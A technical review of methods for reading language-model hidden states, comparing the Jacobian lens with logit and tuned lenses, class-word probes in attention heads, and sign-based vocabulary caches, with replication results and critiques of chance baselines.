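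Fitting $J_\ell$ takes one backward pass for each coordinate of the hidden state on each prompt. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 prompts, that is about four million passes, but Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat both older lenses on their tests. *JLence*, one developer's unreviewed reproduction on a laptop, took about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 13 minutes for one with 7 billion, using a small set of texts. *DV-Lens* (2026) points out that finding the direction for a single word, such as "France", doesn't require the full matrix, because one backward pass per prompt from that word's score gives $J_\ell^{\top} w$ directly.

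Small implementation choices affect the lens. By default, Gurnee and colleagues differentiate the second-to-last layer's output, because including the last layer sometimes makes the readings noisier. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* warns against recording the hidden state that enters a layer instead of the state that leaves it. This mistake produces the neighbouring layer's lens, which has a cosine of 0.96 with the correct one, so the bug looks like noise.

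### Three ways to take a reading

The simplest way to use any of these lenses is to rank the vocabulary and look at the top few words. This needs no list of candidates, so it can turn up concepts nobody thought to look for. But some word always ranks first, so a top rank alone doesn't show that the hidden state represents that concept.

One can also score a single chosen word by its inner product or cosine with the hidden state, as Gurnee and colleagues do to test whether a concept's score exceeds a threshold. Overlap between related words distorts these scores too. With the earlier directions for France, $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, and Italy, $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, the hidden state $h = (1.8, 0, 2.4)$ is three times the France direction and contains no Italy, but its inner product is 3 with France and 1.92 with Italy.

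Sparse decomposition deals with this overlap. It looks for a short list of words whose directions, with non-negative weights, add up to something close to the hidden state:

$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, v_i , \qquad c_i \ge 0 .$$

In the example, the answer is 3 times France alone. Tens of thousands of directions have too many combinations to try them all, so Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, which repeatedly adds the direction that best matches what remains unexplained and then adjusts the weights. They usually stop at 25 words or fewer, because beyond about that number, J-lens directions typically explain no more of the hidden state than random directions do. With more directions than coordinates, many different sums fit equally well, so the list depends on $k$ and on the search procedure.

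### Why averaging matters

A derivative from a single prompt combines the hidden state's tendency to make the model say "France" with effects of France that are specific to that prompt. For example, in a quiz where A stands for France and B for Spain, strengthening France in the hidden state raises the score of "A". In another quiz, A may stand for Spain. Averaging over many prompts largely cancels the effects on "A" but preserves the effect on the word "France", because that effect recurs across prompts.

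Hernandez and colleagues had also built linear maps from Jacobians, but each map covered only one relation. Their map for "plays instrument", for example, takes the representation of "Miles Davis" to that of "trumpet". The J-lens averages across relations, so only effects common to many uses remain.

Averaging does not remove associations that hold across many prompts. If strengthening the concept of France regularly makes "Paris" more likely, the J-lens direction for "Paris" will contain some of France. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the model had read only the word "shark", and the top J-lens words included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A word near the top of the list may therefore name something related to the concept rather than the concept itself.

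It isn't obvious that an average of local slopes should say much about a whole hidden state, which is not a small change. Yan and colleagues offer a justification. They treat the average future final state as a function $f$ of the hidden state $h$ and ask which straight-line map predicts it best. If the hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian is exactly the slope of that map:

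$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1} .$$

The function $f(h) = h^3$, whose slope is $3h^2$, illustrates both the result and its limit. If $h$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $h$ is instead $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has slope 1 because $h^3 = h$ at both points. So the J-lens can overstate or understate an effect when hidden states are far from normally distributed.

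Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. These are mainly pairs where the source and target positions are the same or close together, plus pairs involving a few special positions that influence many others or are influenced by many. A minority of terms therefore dominates the J-lens average. They report that keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians improved the readings, which suggests that the remaining terms add mostly noise.

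### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt whose answer is "red" and which requires the model to identify Mars as an intermediate step. The J-lens's top words were first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but in the layers below those it gave only word fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

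This is because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, by whatever route. If a hidden state contains the tower and the fact that the prompt asks for a capital, "Paris" is a good guess, and the fitted map can produce it before the model has computed the answer. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives this explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He argues that a regression picks up everything correlated with the current concept, including what later layers will compute from it. An infinitesimal change is too small to trigger that later computation.

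The theorem of Yan and colleagues, which equates the average Jacobian with a regression slope, need not contradict him, because their $f$ depends on only one hidden state. The model's output also depends on the hidden states at other positions. When neighbouring hidden states are correlated, a regression on one of them attributes to it some of the others' effect on the output, whereas a derivative holds the others fixed. The two methods can therefore differ even when every hidden state is normally distributed.

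The tuned lens is even less useful in the early layers, where its matrix is close to the identity and its advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from the offset $b_\ell$. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. The offset is the same for every hidden state, so the improvement in prediction has nothing to do with the prompt.

### Which layers give sensible readings

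In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues find coherent J-lens readings from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. They base this range on several measurements that change at roughly the same points. Before 38%, no small group of words scores clearly above the rest, and the top word changes from one token to the next. Within the range, the same word often stays on top across neighbouring positions, as one would expect of a topic. In the last layers, the top word increasingly matches the token that the model is about to produce.

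The change near the end occurs because $J_\ell$ is close to the identity matrix there and the hidden state has to give the next token a high score, so any of the lenses will find that token. At the layer whose output the Jacobian describes, $J_\ell$ is exactly the identity. In one experiment, the model copied a sentence containing "crookedly" while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits. At the token "ook", the top J-lens word was "orange" over a range of layers, but in the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word.

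The readings in the first third of the layers may be noisy because the early hidden states contain little that a word could name, or because the J-lens fails to find what they contain. The method is at least partly responsible. In early layers, the J-lens directions for the whole vocabulary crowd into a small subspace, so different words are hard to tell apart. Yan and colleagues also found that the error of the linear approximation in Qwen3-8B grows with distance from the output. *R-Lens* changes how the backward pass handles some of the model's operations and reports clearer words from earlier layers. If this result holds up, the early hidden states contain some nameable content that the J-lens misses.

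But the model itself also changes at around 38% of its depth. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country name, and replaced the name's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. Across sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, they measured, without using a lens, where the hidden state fell on the line between the two pure cases. In early layers, its position followed the mixing proportion smoothly. From about 38% onwards, it sat close to one country or the other. This supports a real transition at that depth, but it doesn't show that earlier layers hold nothing readable. When the sentence named one country unambiguously, that country appeared in the J-lens after only a few layers.

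The range of useful layers also varies between models, so a J-lens user has to find it for each one. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda found the middle range less clean and apparently made up of two or three overlapping bands. On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, *JLence* found "France" at the top of the list at layer 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, well inside the first third.

### How the three lenses compare on Claude

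To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that can be named with a single token and appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets cover multi-step facts, associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words.

A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if the concept's word is among its top $k$ words at any layer, at one position chosen in advance. Each lens's score is the area under the curve of the share of concepts recovered against $\log k$. A lens that always ranked the right word first would score 1.

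The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the token after the reading position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token reveals little.

A high rank doesn't prove that the model uses the direction. Gurnee and colleagues therefore removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden state and measured how much the output changed. On the multi-step facts, removing J-lens directions changed it about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the older lenses' directions. Swaps along J-lens directions also changed the model's answer more often, at three model sizes. Since removing the older lenses' directions still had about half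 the effect, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in calling those lenses largely useless for intervention.

The J-lens was the worst at predicting the model's next token. Through most of the network, its KL divergence from the model's output was higher than the logit lens's, while the tuned lens had the lowest at every depth. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, since the J-lens isn't meant to predict the output. Someone who judges lenses by next-token prediction will therefore rank them in nearly the reverse order.

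The measure used on the six sets counts a success at any layer, so it barely rewards finding a concept early. It also doesn't account for how many irrelevant words rank alongside the right one, which matters to anyone who doesn't know the right word in advance. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens that count only effects on the current position do just slightly better than the logit lens on these tests. He thinks most of the measured advantage comes from counting effects on later tokens. For example, at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to come later.

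### A partial replication on Qwen

Nanda and co-workers Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia used an advance draft of the paper to rebuild the J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They averaged over 25 prompts instead of 1,000 and skipped the first four tokens of each, whose hidden states are unusually long vectors. They also had to write new test prompts suited to a weaker model.

They measured reading by the harmonic mean of the concept's rank. For ranks 1 and 100 this is about 2, so a few very good readings can outweigh many poor ones. They measured swaps by the change in the probability of the answer that should follow from the new concept.

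| Prompt set | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Translation | Replicated, for both reading and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others; Nanda counts it as replicated |
| Multi-step facts | Swapping the concept had a weak effect; swapping the answer always worked better |
| Poetry | Not replicated |
| Arithmetic | Not replicated |

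The result for multi-step facts raises the most doubt about the J-lens. If swapping "Paris" for another capital works better than swapping "France" for another country, the France direction may have an effect only because it overlaps with the Paris direction. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and involved pairs that are linearly related in this way. In the original experiments on Claude, swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers worked considerably better than swapping the answer there, which is evidence against the overlap explanation for Claude. For the poetry and arithmetic results, Nanda thinks an error by his team or the use of a less capable model is a plausible explanation.

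The team also ran the method on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Fitting on four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 processors, and the lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it closely. Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

### Why it failed on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, produced the opposite ranking. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts not used for fitting. The logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 at all 11 layers tested. The J-lens's median rank was in the thousands in early layers and fell to between about 5 and 38 only in the last two. On GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two lenses were nearly tied at the other, with ranks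 of 220 and 221. Fitting on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

The choice of measure explains much of this. The J-lens also came last on Claude at next-token prediction, so we should expect it to lose on GPT-2. *JLence* provides a more direct check by trying two measures on the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers at picking the model's next token, but the J-lens did far better on a prompt asking for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower.

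| Model | Measure | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Median rank of the next token, early layers | within 1–43 | thousands |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rank of "Paris", middle layers | 173–7,962 | 2–4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rank of "Paris", middle layers | 50,000–120,000 | 11–61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Share of top words matching the next token, layer 19 | 0.027 | 0.107 |
| Gemma-2-9b | Share of top words matching the next token, layers 19–26 | 0.062–0.080 | 0.11–0.14 |

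The ranks of "Paris" come from a single prompt, in which "Paris" is the answer and France is the hidden step. The Eiffel Tower is also associated with Paris directly, not only through France. So these rows show that the J-lens can find a relevant word early in a small model, but not that it follows the model's reasoning there.

Model size seems to matter too, though it can't explain the results alone. Within the Qwen2.5 family, with the same code and next-token measure, the J-lens went from level or behind at 1.5 billion parameters to clearly ahead in the middle layers at 7 billion. But GPT-2 medium showed no such improvement over GPT-2 small, despite being almost three times as large. On Claude, presumably much larger than any of these, the J-lens was again the worst predictor, at least by KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution and not just the top word.

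The J-lens probably failed partly because it was tested on GPT-2. The logit lens works unusually well on that model, as Belrose and colleagues observed, so the J-lens had less room to improve. But the J-lens also did poorly in absolute terms. On tokens up to five positions ahead, which it should predict well, its loss was about 8 to 9 nats (units of log-probability) higher than the logit lens's. A uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of only 10.8 nats. Unless the logit lens was remarkably good at predicting several tokens ahead, the J-lens must have done worse than a uniform guess, which points to a faulty approximation and not just a different aim.

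Very large values in a few coordinates are a likely cause. GPT-2 is known for such outliers, and the largest entries of the fitted $J_\ell$ were in two of the affected coordinates. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text during fitting improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. This is still far behind the logit lens, but the twentyfold change shows that the fitted $J_\ell$ is very sensitive to a few extreme positions. The test did not include prompts with a hidden intermediate concept, on which the J-lens has an advantage in other experiments, and GPT-2 small may be too weak to solve many of them.

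### Output rows in image classifiers

Hidden states in image classifiers can be read the same way. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a hidden state for each patch, as a language model does for each token. Many versions add one position that doesn't correspond to any patch and compute the class scores from its final hidden state. The output matrix has one row for each class, and the row for "tabby cat" can be used like an unembedding vector.

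Taking the inner product of that row with the hidden states of the patches, or with hidden states from earlier layers, gives a logit lens for images. It can suggest where in the image and at which layer evidence for a cat appears. This requires a stronger assumption than in a language model, because training fits the class rows only to the extra position at the last layer, whereas a language model applies its unembedding vectors at every position.

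Reading with the classifier's rows can also find only the concepts in the classifier's list of classes. It requires no new labels, but training the rows required labelled images. The direction for "tabby cat" depends on the labelled cats in the training set, whereas the unembedding vector of "France" comes from unlabelled text.

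## Using the hidden state of the class word as a probe

The lenses score a hidden state with vectors from the model's output layer, whereas Saurez and colleagues take their direction from the input side. They run the word "France" through the model, record the activity it produces in one attention head, and compare this with the activity a prompt produces in the same head. Both vectors come from the same point in the network, so neither has to be mapped back from the output layer. Experiments are needed to show whether the two vectors align.

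### From class words to a decision

The probe uses one attention head at a time and a list of class tokens, such as "France", "Italy" and "Spain".

1. Run each class token through the model and record the head's output, $h_{t_k}$ for class $k$.
2. Subtract the average of these outputs, $\mu$, from each of them.
3. Scale each centred vector to length 1, which gives one direction $\hat{c}_k$ per class.
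4. Run the prompt, record the same head's output $h$, and subtract $\mu$ from it as well.
5. Compute $(h-\mu)\cdot\hat{c}_k$ for every class and choose the largest.

Saurez and colleagues do not normalize the prompt's vector, so that the score can also reflect how strongly the prompt expresses the class.

Suppose three class words have the vectors below and the prompt has the vector $(4, 0.8, 0.1)$. The raw scores use the words' vectors scaled to length 1, with nothing subtracted.

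| Class | Word's vector | Raw score | Centred direction | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(5,1,0)$ | 4.08 | $(0,1,0)$ | 0.80 |
| B | $(5,0,1)$ | 3.94 | $(0,0,1)$ | 0.10 |
| C | $(5,-1,-1)$ | 3.68 | $(0,-0.71,-0.71)$ | −0.64 |

Class A scores highest either way, but the raw scores are within about 10% of each other because the first coordinate, which all three words share, contributes about 3.9 to each. Subtracting the average, $(5,0,0)$, from the word vectors removes this contribution. Also subtracting the average from the prompt makes no difference in this example, because the centred directions are zero in the first coordinate. In general, the average can overlap more with one centred direction than with another, and then step 4 affects the result.

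Centring can also change which word scores highest. If words A, B and C have the vectors $(5,1,0)$, $(5,0,0.2)$ and $(5,-1,-0.2)$, and the prompt has the vector $(4,0.3,0)$, the raw scores are 3.98, 4.00 and 3.86. B scores highest only because its vector lies closest to the direction that all three words share. After centring, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.

However, centring makes the direction for "France" depend on the other words in the list. If the list contains European countries, centring removes most of what France has in common with Italy. But France's direction still includes what countries have in common if the list is "France", "banana" and "Tuesday", so a prompt about Italy would score high on it.

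The attention head also processes the word and the prompt differently. If "France" is the only token in the input, the head can attend only to it, so its output is its value-output matrix applied to the (normalised) hidden state at "France". In a prompt, the head combines information from several positions. The probe therefore works only if the word's vector, which represents what the head would copy from "France", is similar to the prompt's vector, which represents what the head actually copied from, say, "Eiffel" and "Tower".

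### A version trained on the class words alone

Saurez and colleagues also fit a matrix $W$ that pulls the class words apart, without using any prompts. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log \frac{\exp\big((W h_{t_k})\cdot c_k/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((W h_{t_k})\cdot c_j/\tau\big)} ,$$

where $c_k$ is the stored vector of class word $k$ and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss penalises confusion. The loss is small when each transformed word matches its own stored vector much better than it matches the others. With six classes, $W$ has only six training examples.

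This could help even with prompts that weren't used in training, but only through their inner products with the class words' vectors. Each step of ordinary gradient descent adds multiples of $c_j h_{t_k}^{\top}$ to $W$, and multiplying such a term by a prompt's vector $h$ gives $c_j\,(h_{t_k}\cdot h)$. If $W$ starts as the identity matrix, the final scores are therefore weighted sums of these inner products. In the first example, the inner products were 20.8, 20.1 and 19.1. Centring subtracts their average, 20, which leaves 0.8, 0.1 and −0.9 before scaling. The contrastive version learns different weights, which can make better use of the similarity between the prompt and the class words, but it can't use information about the prompt that isn't reflected in the inner products.

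In another test, Saurez and colleagues trained $W$ on the odd-numbered months. They report that it also classified the even-numbered months, and their two-dimensional plots show those months clustering around the right words.

### A version with sparse autoencoders

The third version compares words and prompts by their features in a sparse autoencoder. Saurez and colleagues train one autoencoder per head on the task's prompts, without labels and without the class words. The encoder turns a head's output into a long list of numbers and keeps only the largest few:

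$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) .$$

The probe then scores the prompt's list against the word's list. If "bird" activates features 3, 17 and 40, and a prompt activates 3, 17 and 90, only features 3 and 17 contribute to the score.

The autoencoders also allow a more direct test of whether class words and their instances align within a head. For each animal class, Saurez and colleagues compared the class word's 32 strongest features with the 32 features most often active across its instances. The two sets shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. Two random sets of 32 from a dictionary of 1,000 features would share about one, so the overlap is far larger than chance would produce.

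But a feature that is active for nearly every animal would be on both lists for every class, so it would add to the overlap without helping to tell birds from fish. The test would be stronger if it also counted how many features "bird" shares with the fish instances. The autoencoder version's 92% accuracy on animals in LLaMA3-8B does suggest that some of the shared features separate the classes.

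### Results on eight tasks

Saurez and colleagues tested all three versions on eight tasks and four models. The animal task has classes such as mammals and reptiles. The cartoon task uses well-known phrases from six characters, including Yoda and Porky Pig, and the author task uses literary quotations. The language task has questions in English, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, German and Chinese, and the emotion task has sentences expressing feelings such as fear or shame. The fruit and company tasks use descriptions that don't name the fruit or company.

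The baseline for comparison was the model's own text answer, taken as the class name with the highest log-likelihood after the prompt. This baseline has its own weaknesses, because class names compete for probability and differ in length. The accuracies for LLaMA3-8B, in percent, were as follows.

| Task | Classes × items | Zero-shot | Contrastive | Sparse autoencoder | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
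| Animals | 6 × 50 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 92.1 | 99.7 |
| Countries | 5 × 39 | 83.0 | 79.6 | 75.6 | 79.5 |
| Cartoon characters | 6 × 50 | 54.5 | 61.3 | 54.3 | 42.0 |
| Authors | 6 × 50 | 63.0 | 75.1 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| Languages | 6 × 50 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Emotions | 6 × 60 | 52.4 | 53.5 | 38.3 | 68.4 |
| Fruits | 4 × 50 | 59.4 | 73.6 | 64.1 | 49.0 |
| Companies | 4 × 50 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 88.5 |

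Guessing would give between 17% and 25%, so every zero-shot result is far above chance. The ranges for Llama3.2-3B (44% to 92%) and Mistral (46% to 98%) are similar. Across the four models, the zero-shot probe beat the text answer in 15 of 32 comparisons. It always won on countries and cartoon characters and always lost on animals and emotions.

Saurez and colleagues write that the contrastive version consistently outperforms the zero-shot one. It did better in 25 of the 32 comparisons, often by a large margin. On companies in GPT-2 small, for example, it scored 63% against the zero-shot probe's 29%. It did worse on languages in all four models, on countries in both Llama models and on fruits in Mistral.

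### The best head out of many

All the probe results come from the best single head, chosen using the labels. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and LLaMA3-8B has 1,024, so the best one would look better than chance even if no head contained anything useful.

For six equally likely classes and 300 items, the chance accuracy is 16.7%, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{6}\times\tfrac{5}{6}}{300}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

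The highest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 144 useless heads would reach about 22%. The levels below come from the same calculation for every task and are listed next to the zero-shot results for GPT-2 small.

| Task | Chance | Best of 144 useless heads | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 16.7 | 22 | 25.4 |
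| Countries | 20.0 | 28 | 37.6 |
| Cartoon characters | 16.7 | 22 | 20.8 |
| Authors | 16.7 | 22 | 20.1 |
| Languages | 16.7 | 22 | 88.1 |
| Emotions | 16.7 | 22 | 17.4 |
| Fruits | 25.0 | 33 | 33.9 |
| Companies | 25.0 | 33 | 29.1 |

On GPT-2, the zero-shot probe clearly works for languages and probably for countries. The result for animals is only slightly above what selection alone could produce, and the other five results give no evidence that the probe found anything. Some are below the level for useless heads, which is possible because heads are not independent and a useless head doesn't have to guess at random. For example, a head that assigns every prompt to the same class always scores exactly 16.7% on six classes of equal size.

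Choosing the best of 1,024 heads can't explain the results on the larger models. If every head guessed at random, the best would score about 24% on a six-class task with 300 items, and LLaMA3-8B's lowest score on such a task was 54%. The choice also conveys at most 10 bits of information about the labels, far too little to encode the answers to 300 prompts. When several heads are good, luck will still partly determine which one scores highest, and this might add a few percentage points to its measured accuracy.

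The bigger problem is that someone with no labelled prompts wouldn't know which head to use. A table of the best heads also doesn't show how the typical head performs. A fairer test would be to choose the head using half of the prompts and measure its accuracy on the other half. If the head could be chosen well without labels, for example by taking the one in which the class words lie farthest apart, the whole procedure would be zero-shot.

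Selection also favors the probe over the text answer, because the probe's score is the best of 1,024 readings and the text answer is a single reading. The probe's lead on cartoon characters, 54% to 42%, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that hidden states contain knowledge missing from the model's answers.

### What the tasks measure

The method is most interesting for implicit prompts, but few of the eight tasks use them in the sense of "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The animal instances are names of species. A model may place "sparrow" close to "bird" from the first layers onwards, just as it may place "Paris" close to "France", so this task tests whether a word lines up with its category. In the language task, every word of a Spanish question is evidence that the text is Spanish. Fruits and companies, with descriptions like the one about Newton and gravity, come closest to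 the intended kind of prompt. There the zero-shot probe scored 59% and 80% on LLaMA3-8B, with four classes each. (Saurez and colleagues also use these two tasks to study the two meanings of "Apple".)

It isn't clear what the countries task is. The main text gives the Eiffel Tower prompt as an example of the implicit sentences, but the appendix describes all the countries in the world, grouped by continent. The appendix fits the numbers better, since five classes of 39 make 195 items, the usual count of the world's countries, and five is a plausible number of continents. If the appendix is right, the 83% measures how well country names line up with continent names and doesn't measure whether the model can recognise France from a landmark.

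The descriptions of other tasks also conflict. The emotion task has six classes of 60 in one place and seven labels with 600 examples in another, and the author task has either six authors with 50 quotations each or seven with 20 each. The accuracies fit neither version, because all four text-answer scores are multiples of 1/160 for authors and of 1/500 for emotions. The zero-shot probe's 84.22% on animals can't be a share of 300 items, since 252 correct answers would give 84.00% and 253 would give 84.33%. It could be an average over classes of unequal size or over several runs. The probe and the text answer may have been scored on different items or averaged differently, so small gaps between them don't mean much.

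Saurez and colleagues leave out trained probes because of "their tendency to overfit". Held-out prompts would have addressed that, and the comparison would have been useful. The zero-shot probe gets 52% on emotions, which may be because the head contains little information about them, or because it contains plenty along a direction that the word "fear" doesn't share. A trained probe scoring 55% would suggest the first explanation, and one scoring 90% would suggest the second.

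### Bag of Dims: a record for every word in the vocabulary

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla) extends the idea from a few class words to the entire vocabulary. The method runs each token through the model separately and stores only the sign of each coordinate of the resulting hidden state. For Qwen3-32B, with about 152,000 tokens and 5,120 coordinates, the stored signs take up 93 megabytes per layer.

To read a category such as "animal", Nalagatla starts with 50 anchor tokens, chosen by hand, that belong to it. For each coordinate $d$, let $p_d^{+}$ be the share of anchors that are positive there and $p_d^{-}$ the share of the remaining vocabulary that is. The coordinate's score is

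$$\frac{1+\lvert p_d^{+}-p_d^{-}\rvert}{2} .$$

If 45 of the 50 anchors and 40% of the other tokens are positive, the score is $(1+0.9-0.4)/2 = 0.75$. The score equals the coordinate's AUC, the probability that a random member of the category ranks above a random non-member, with ties counting half. The score is 0.5 for an uninformative coordinate and 1 for a perfect one.

The method keeps the coordinates that score at least 0.75 and records the sign that the anchors usually have on each. To test a new token, it computes the share of these coordinates on which the token has the expected sign. If the category has 40 coordinates and "otter" matches on 34 of them, its score is 0.85. The method is training-free because it has no weights to fit, but it is not zero-shot, since a list of 50 animal words is still a set of labelled examples, although an easy one to make.

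*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), a revision of this work, describes a version that needs no list. It starts from a single token and collects the 60 tokens whose signs agree most with that token's. The neighbours of "France" are a mixture of French words, other countries such as Spain and Germany, and the cities Paris and Rome. A clustering step then separates the neighbours into groups, such as names for Paris and names of other countries, using only the coordinates on which they disagree. The mixed neighbours illustrate a problem for any probe built from one word, because the hidden state at "France" resembles those of many words that don't mean France.

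### How much the start token matters

Nalagatla tested 175 categories, from animals and emotions to code and grammar. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the best single coordinate had an average AUC of 0.80, and combining all the selected coordinates raised this to 0.98. The revision adds the model's start-of-text token before each word, because that token began every training sequence.

| Model | Best coordinate, word alone | Best coordinate, after start token | Combined, word alone | Combined, after start token |
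|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.874 | 0.980 | 0.9997 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.772 | 0.877 | 0.975 | 0.9989 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.993 | 0.9983 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.792 | 0.871 | 0.978 | 0.9992 |

(For Gemma, the layer changed too, from the last to one about three quarters of the way through.)

When a start token preceded the word, all 175 categories in Gemma had a coordinate that reached 0.75, compared with only 137 without it. Nalagatla had found that Gemma's middle layers were much harder to read than its first and last ones, and took this to mean that the model reorganises its representations there. Adding the start token removed this difference.

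Nalagatla's explanation for differences between models no longer holds either. It attributed weaker results to a low ratio of coordinates to vocabulary size, but on a test of word senses Qwen3-32B did worst while two models with lower ratios did well. The revision does not explain the remaining differences. The same detail could matter for the class-word probe of Saurez and colleagues, which depends on the vectors of a few isolated words.

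### Chance levels for the best coordinate

Picking the best of several thousand coordinates raises the same problem as picking the best head, but here Nalagatla includes a control, which repeats the whole procedure with 100 random sets of tokens in place of the anchors. In the revision, the best coordinate for a random set of 50 tokens scores up to about 0.65, so a real category has to score above that, rather than above 0.5. Almost the same control would work for attention heads, by shuffling the prompts' labels, picking the best head again, and measuring its score.

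The control depends on the size of the anchor sets, which is uncertain. Nalagatla and colleagues describe 50 anchors per category, but in a separate test on Gemma they kept the 153 categories with at least ten single-token anchors, and the median was 11. Tokens in a small set are much more likely to all share a sign by chance. For 11 random tokens on a balanced coordinate, the probability is $2/2^{11}$, or about 0.1%. This would happen on two or three of Gemma's 2,560 coordinates, and each of those would score 0.75. If the main results also used sets that small, the proper chance level would be nearer to 0.75 than to 0.65. The average best score of 0.877 would still be above it, but by less.

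The test on Gemma provides better evidence because it scored anchors that had played no part in choosing the coordinates. The combined reading had an AUC of 0.990, but telling an animal word from a random token is easy. Nalagatla also tried harder comparisons, such as animals against foods and body parts, and the average AUC was 0.977.

### Do single coordinates carry the meaning?

Nalagatla concludes that each coordinate works like an independent switch, with its sign encoding content and its size encoding confidence. This would be surprising because a transformer's architecture gives individual coordinates no special role, although training may give them one.

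Counting matching signs can work even if no coordinate means anything. If two vectors form an angle $\theta$, they have the same sign along a randomly chosen direction with probability

$$1 - \frac{\theta}{180^\circ} .$$

Vectors at a right angle have matching signs on half of the directions, and vectors at 60° on two thirds. With 2,560 coordinates, this share varies randomly by only about one percentage point, so it gives a good estimate of the angle. The method may therefore be a coarse way of measuring cosines, which needs no special coordinates.

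Randomly rotating all the hidden states before taking their signs would be a good way to distinguish the two explanations. If the readings stayed just as good, the original coordinates would not be special. Other controls do not settle the question. In untrained models, the best coordinate's score falls to between 0.60 and 0.68, which shows that the structure comes from training, but training could make either directions or individual coordinates meaningful. Nalagatla also trained linear probes and found that their weights almost always had the same signs as the method's votes. Any linear probe gives each coordinate a weight, though, so this only shows that correlations between coordinates rarely reverse a vote.

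Interventions show that groups of coordinates affect the model's output. Nalagatla flipped the signs of a category's coordinates near the end of the model, which lowered the logits of the category's words by about 5 to 24 in most cases. Flipping the same number of random coordinates had much less effect. But the drop appeared only after 200 to 500 coordinates were flipped, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each coordinate is a switch that can be read on its own.

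A category can also be readable at a layer where changing it has no effect. In Qwen3-32B, readings were about equally accurate at layer 48 (0.91) and layer 60 (0.90), but reversing the signs had an effect only at layer 60. Nalagatla suggests that when the change comes earlier, later layers rebuild the category from the rest of the text.

The revision also compares the coordinates best for reading a category with the signs of its words' unembedding vectors. The two are almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. This fits the earlier finding that a word's input and output vectors differ, and it means a class-word probe and a logit lens can measure along very different directions even when they use the same word.

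### From isolated words to running text

The cache contains isolated words, but a probe has to work on words in sentences. When Nalagatla and colleagues applied the stored categories to 25,600 tokens of ordinary text, the AUC fell to between 0.82 and 0.96. About 58% of coordinates kept the sign they had for the isolated word, only slightly more than the roughly 50% expected for unrelated sign patterns. By the formula above, 58% agreement corresponds to an angle of about 76° and a cosine of 0.25. The categories remained readable because the coordinates that changed sign were mostly small ones outside the selected set.

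Most of this concerns words in the text that belong to the category, such as "owl" for birds. A test with ambiguous words comes closer to measuring meaning. Nalagatla and colleagues put the same word into two sentences, one of which used it in the category's sense. "Train" matched 93% of the vehicle coordinates when it meant the vehicle and 45% in "train the network". Across the four models, the sentence using the category's sense scored higher in 69% to 83% of cases. The failures include "copper", which scored higher for metals in the sentence where it meant something else.

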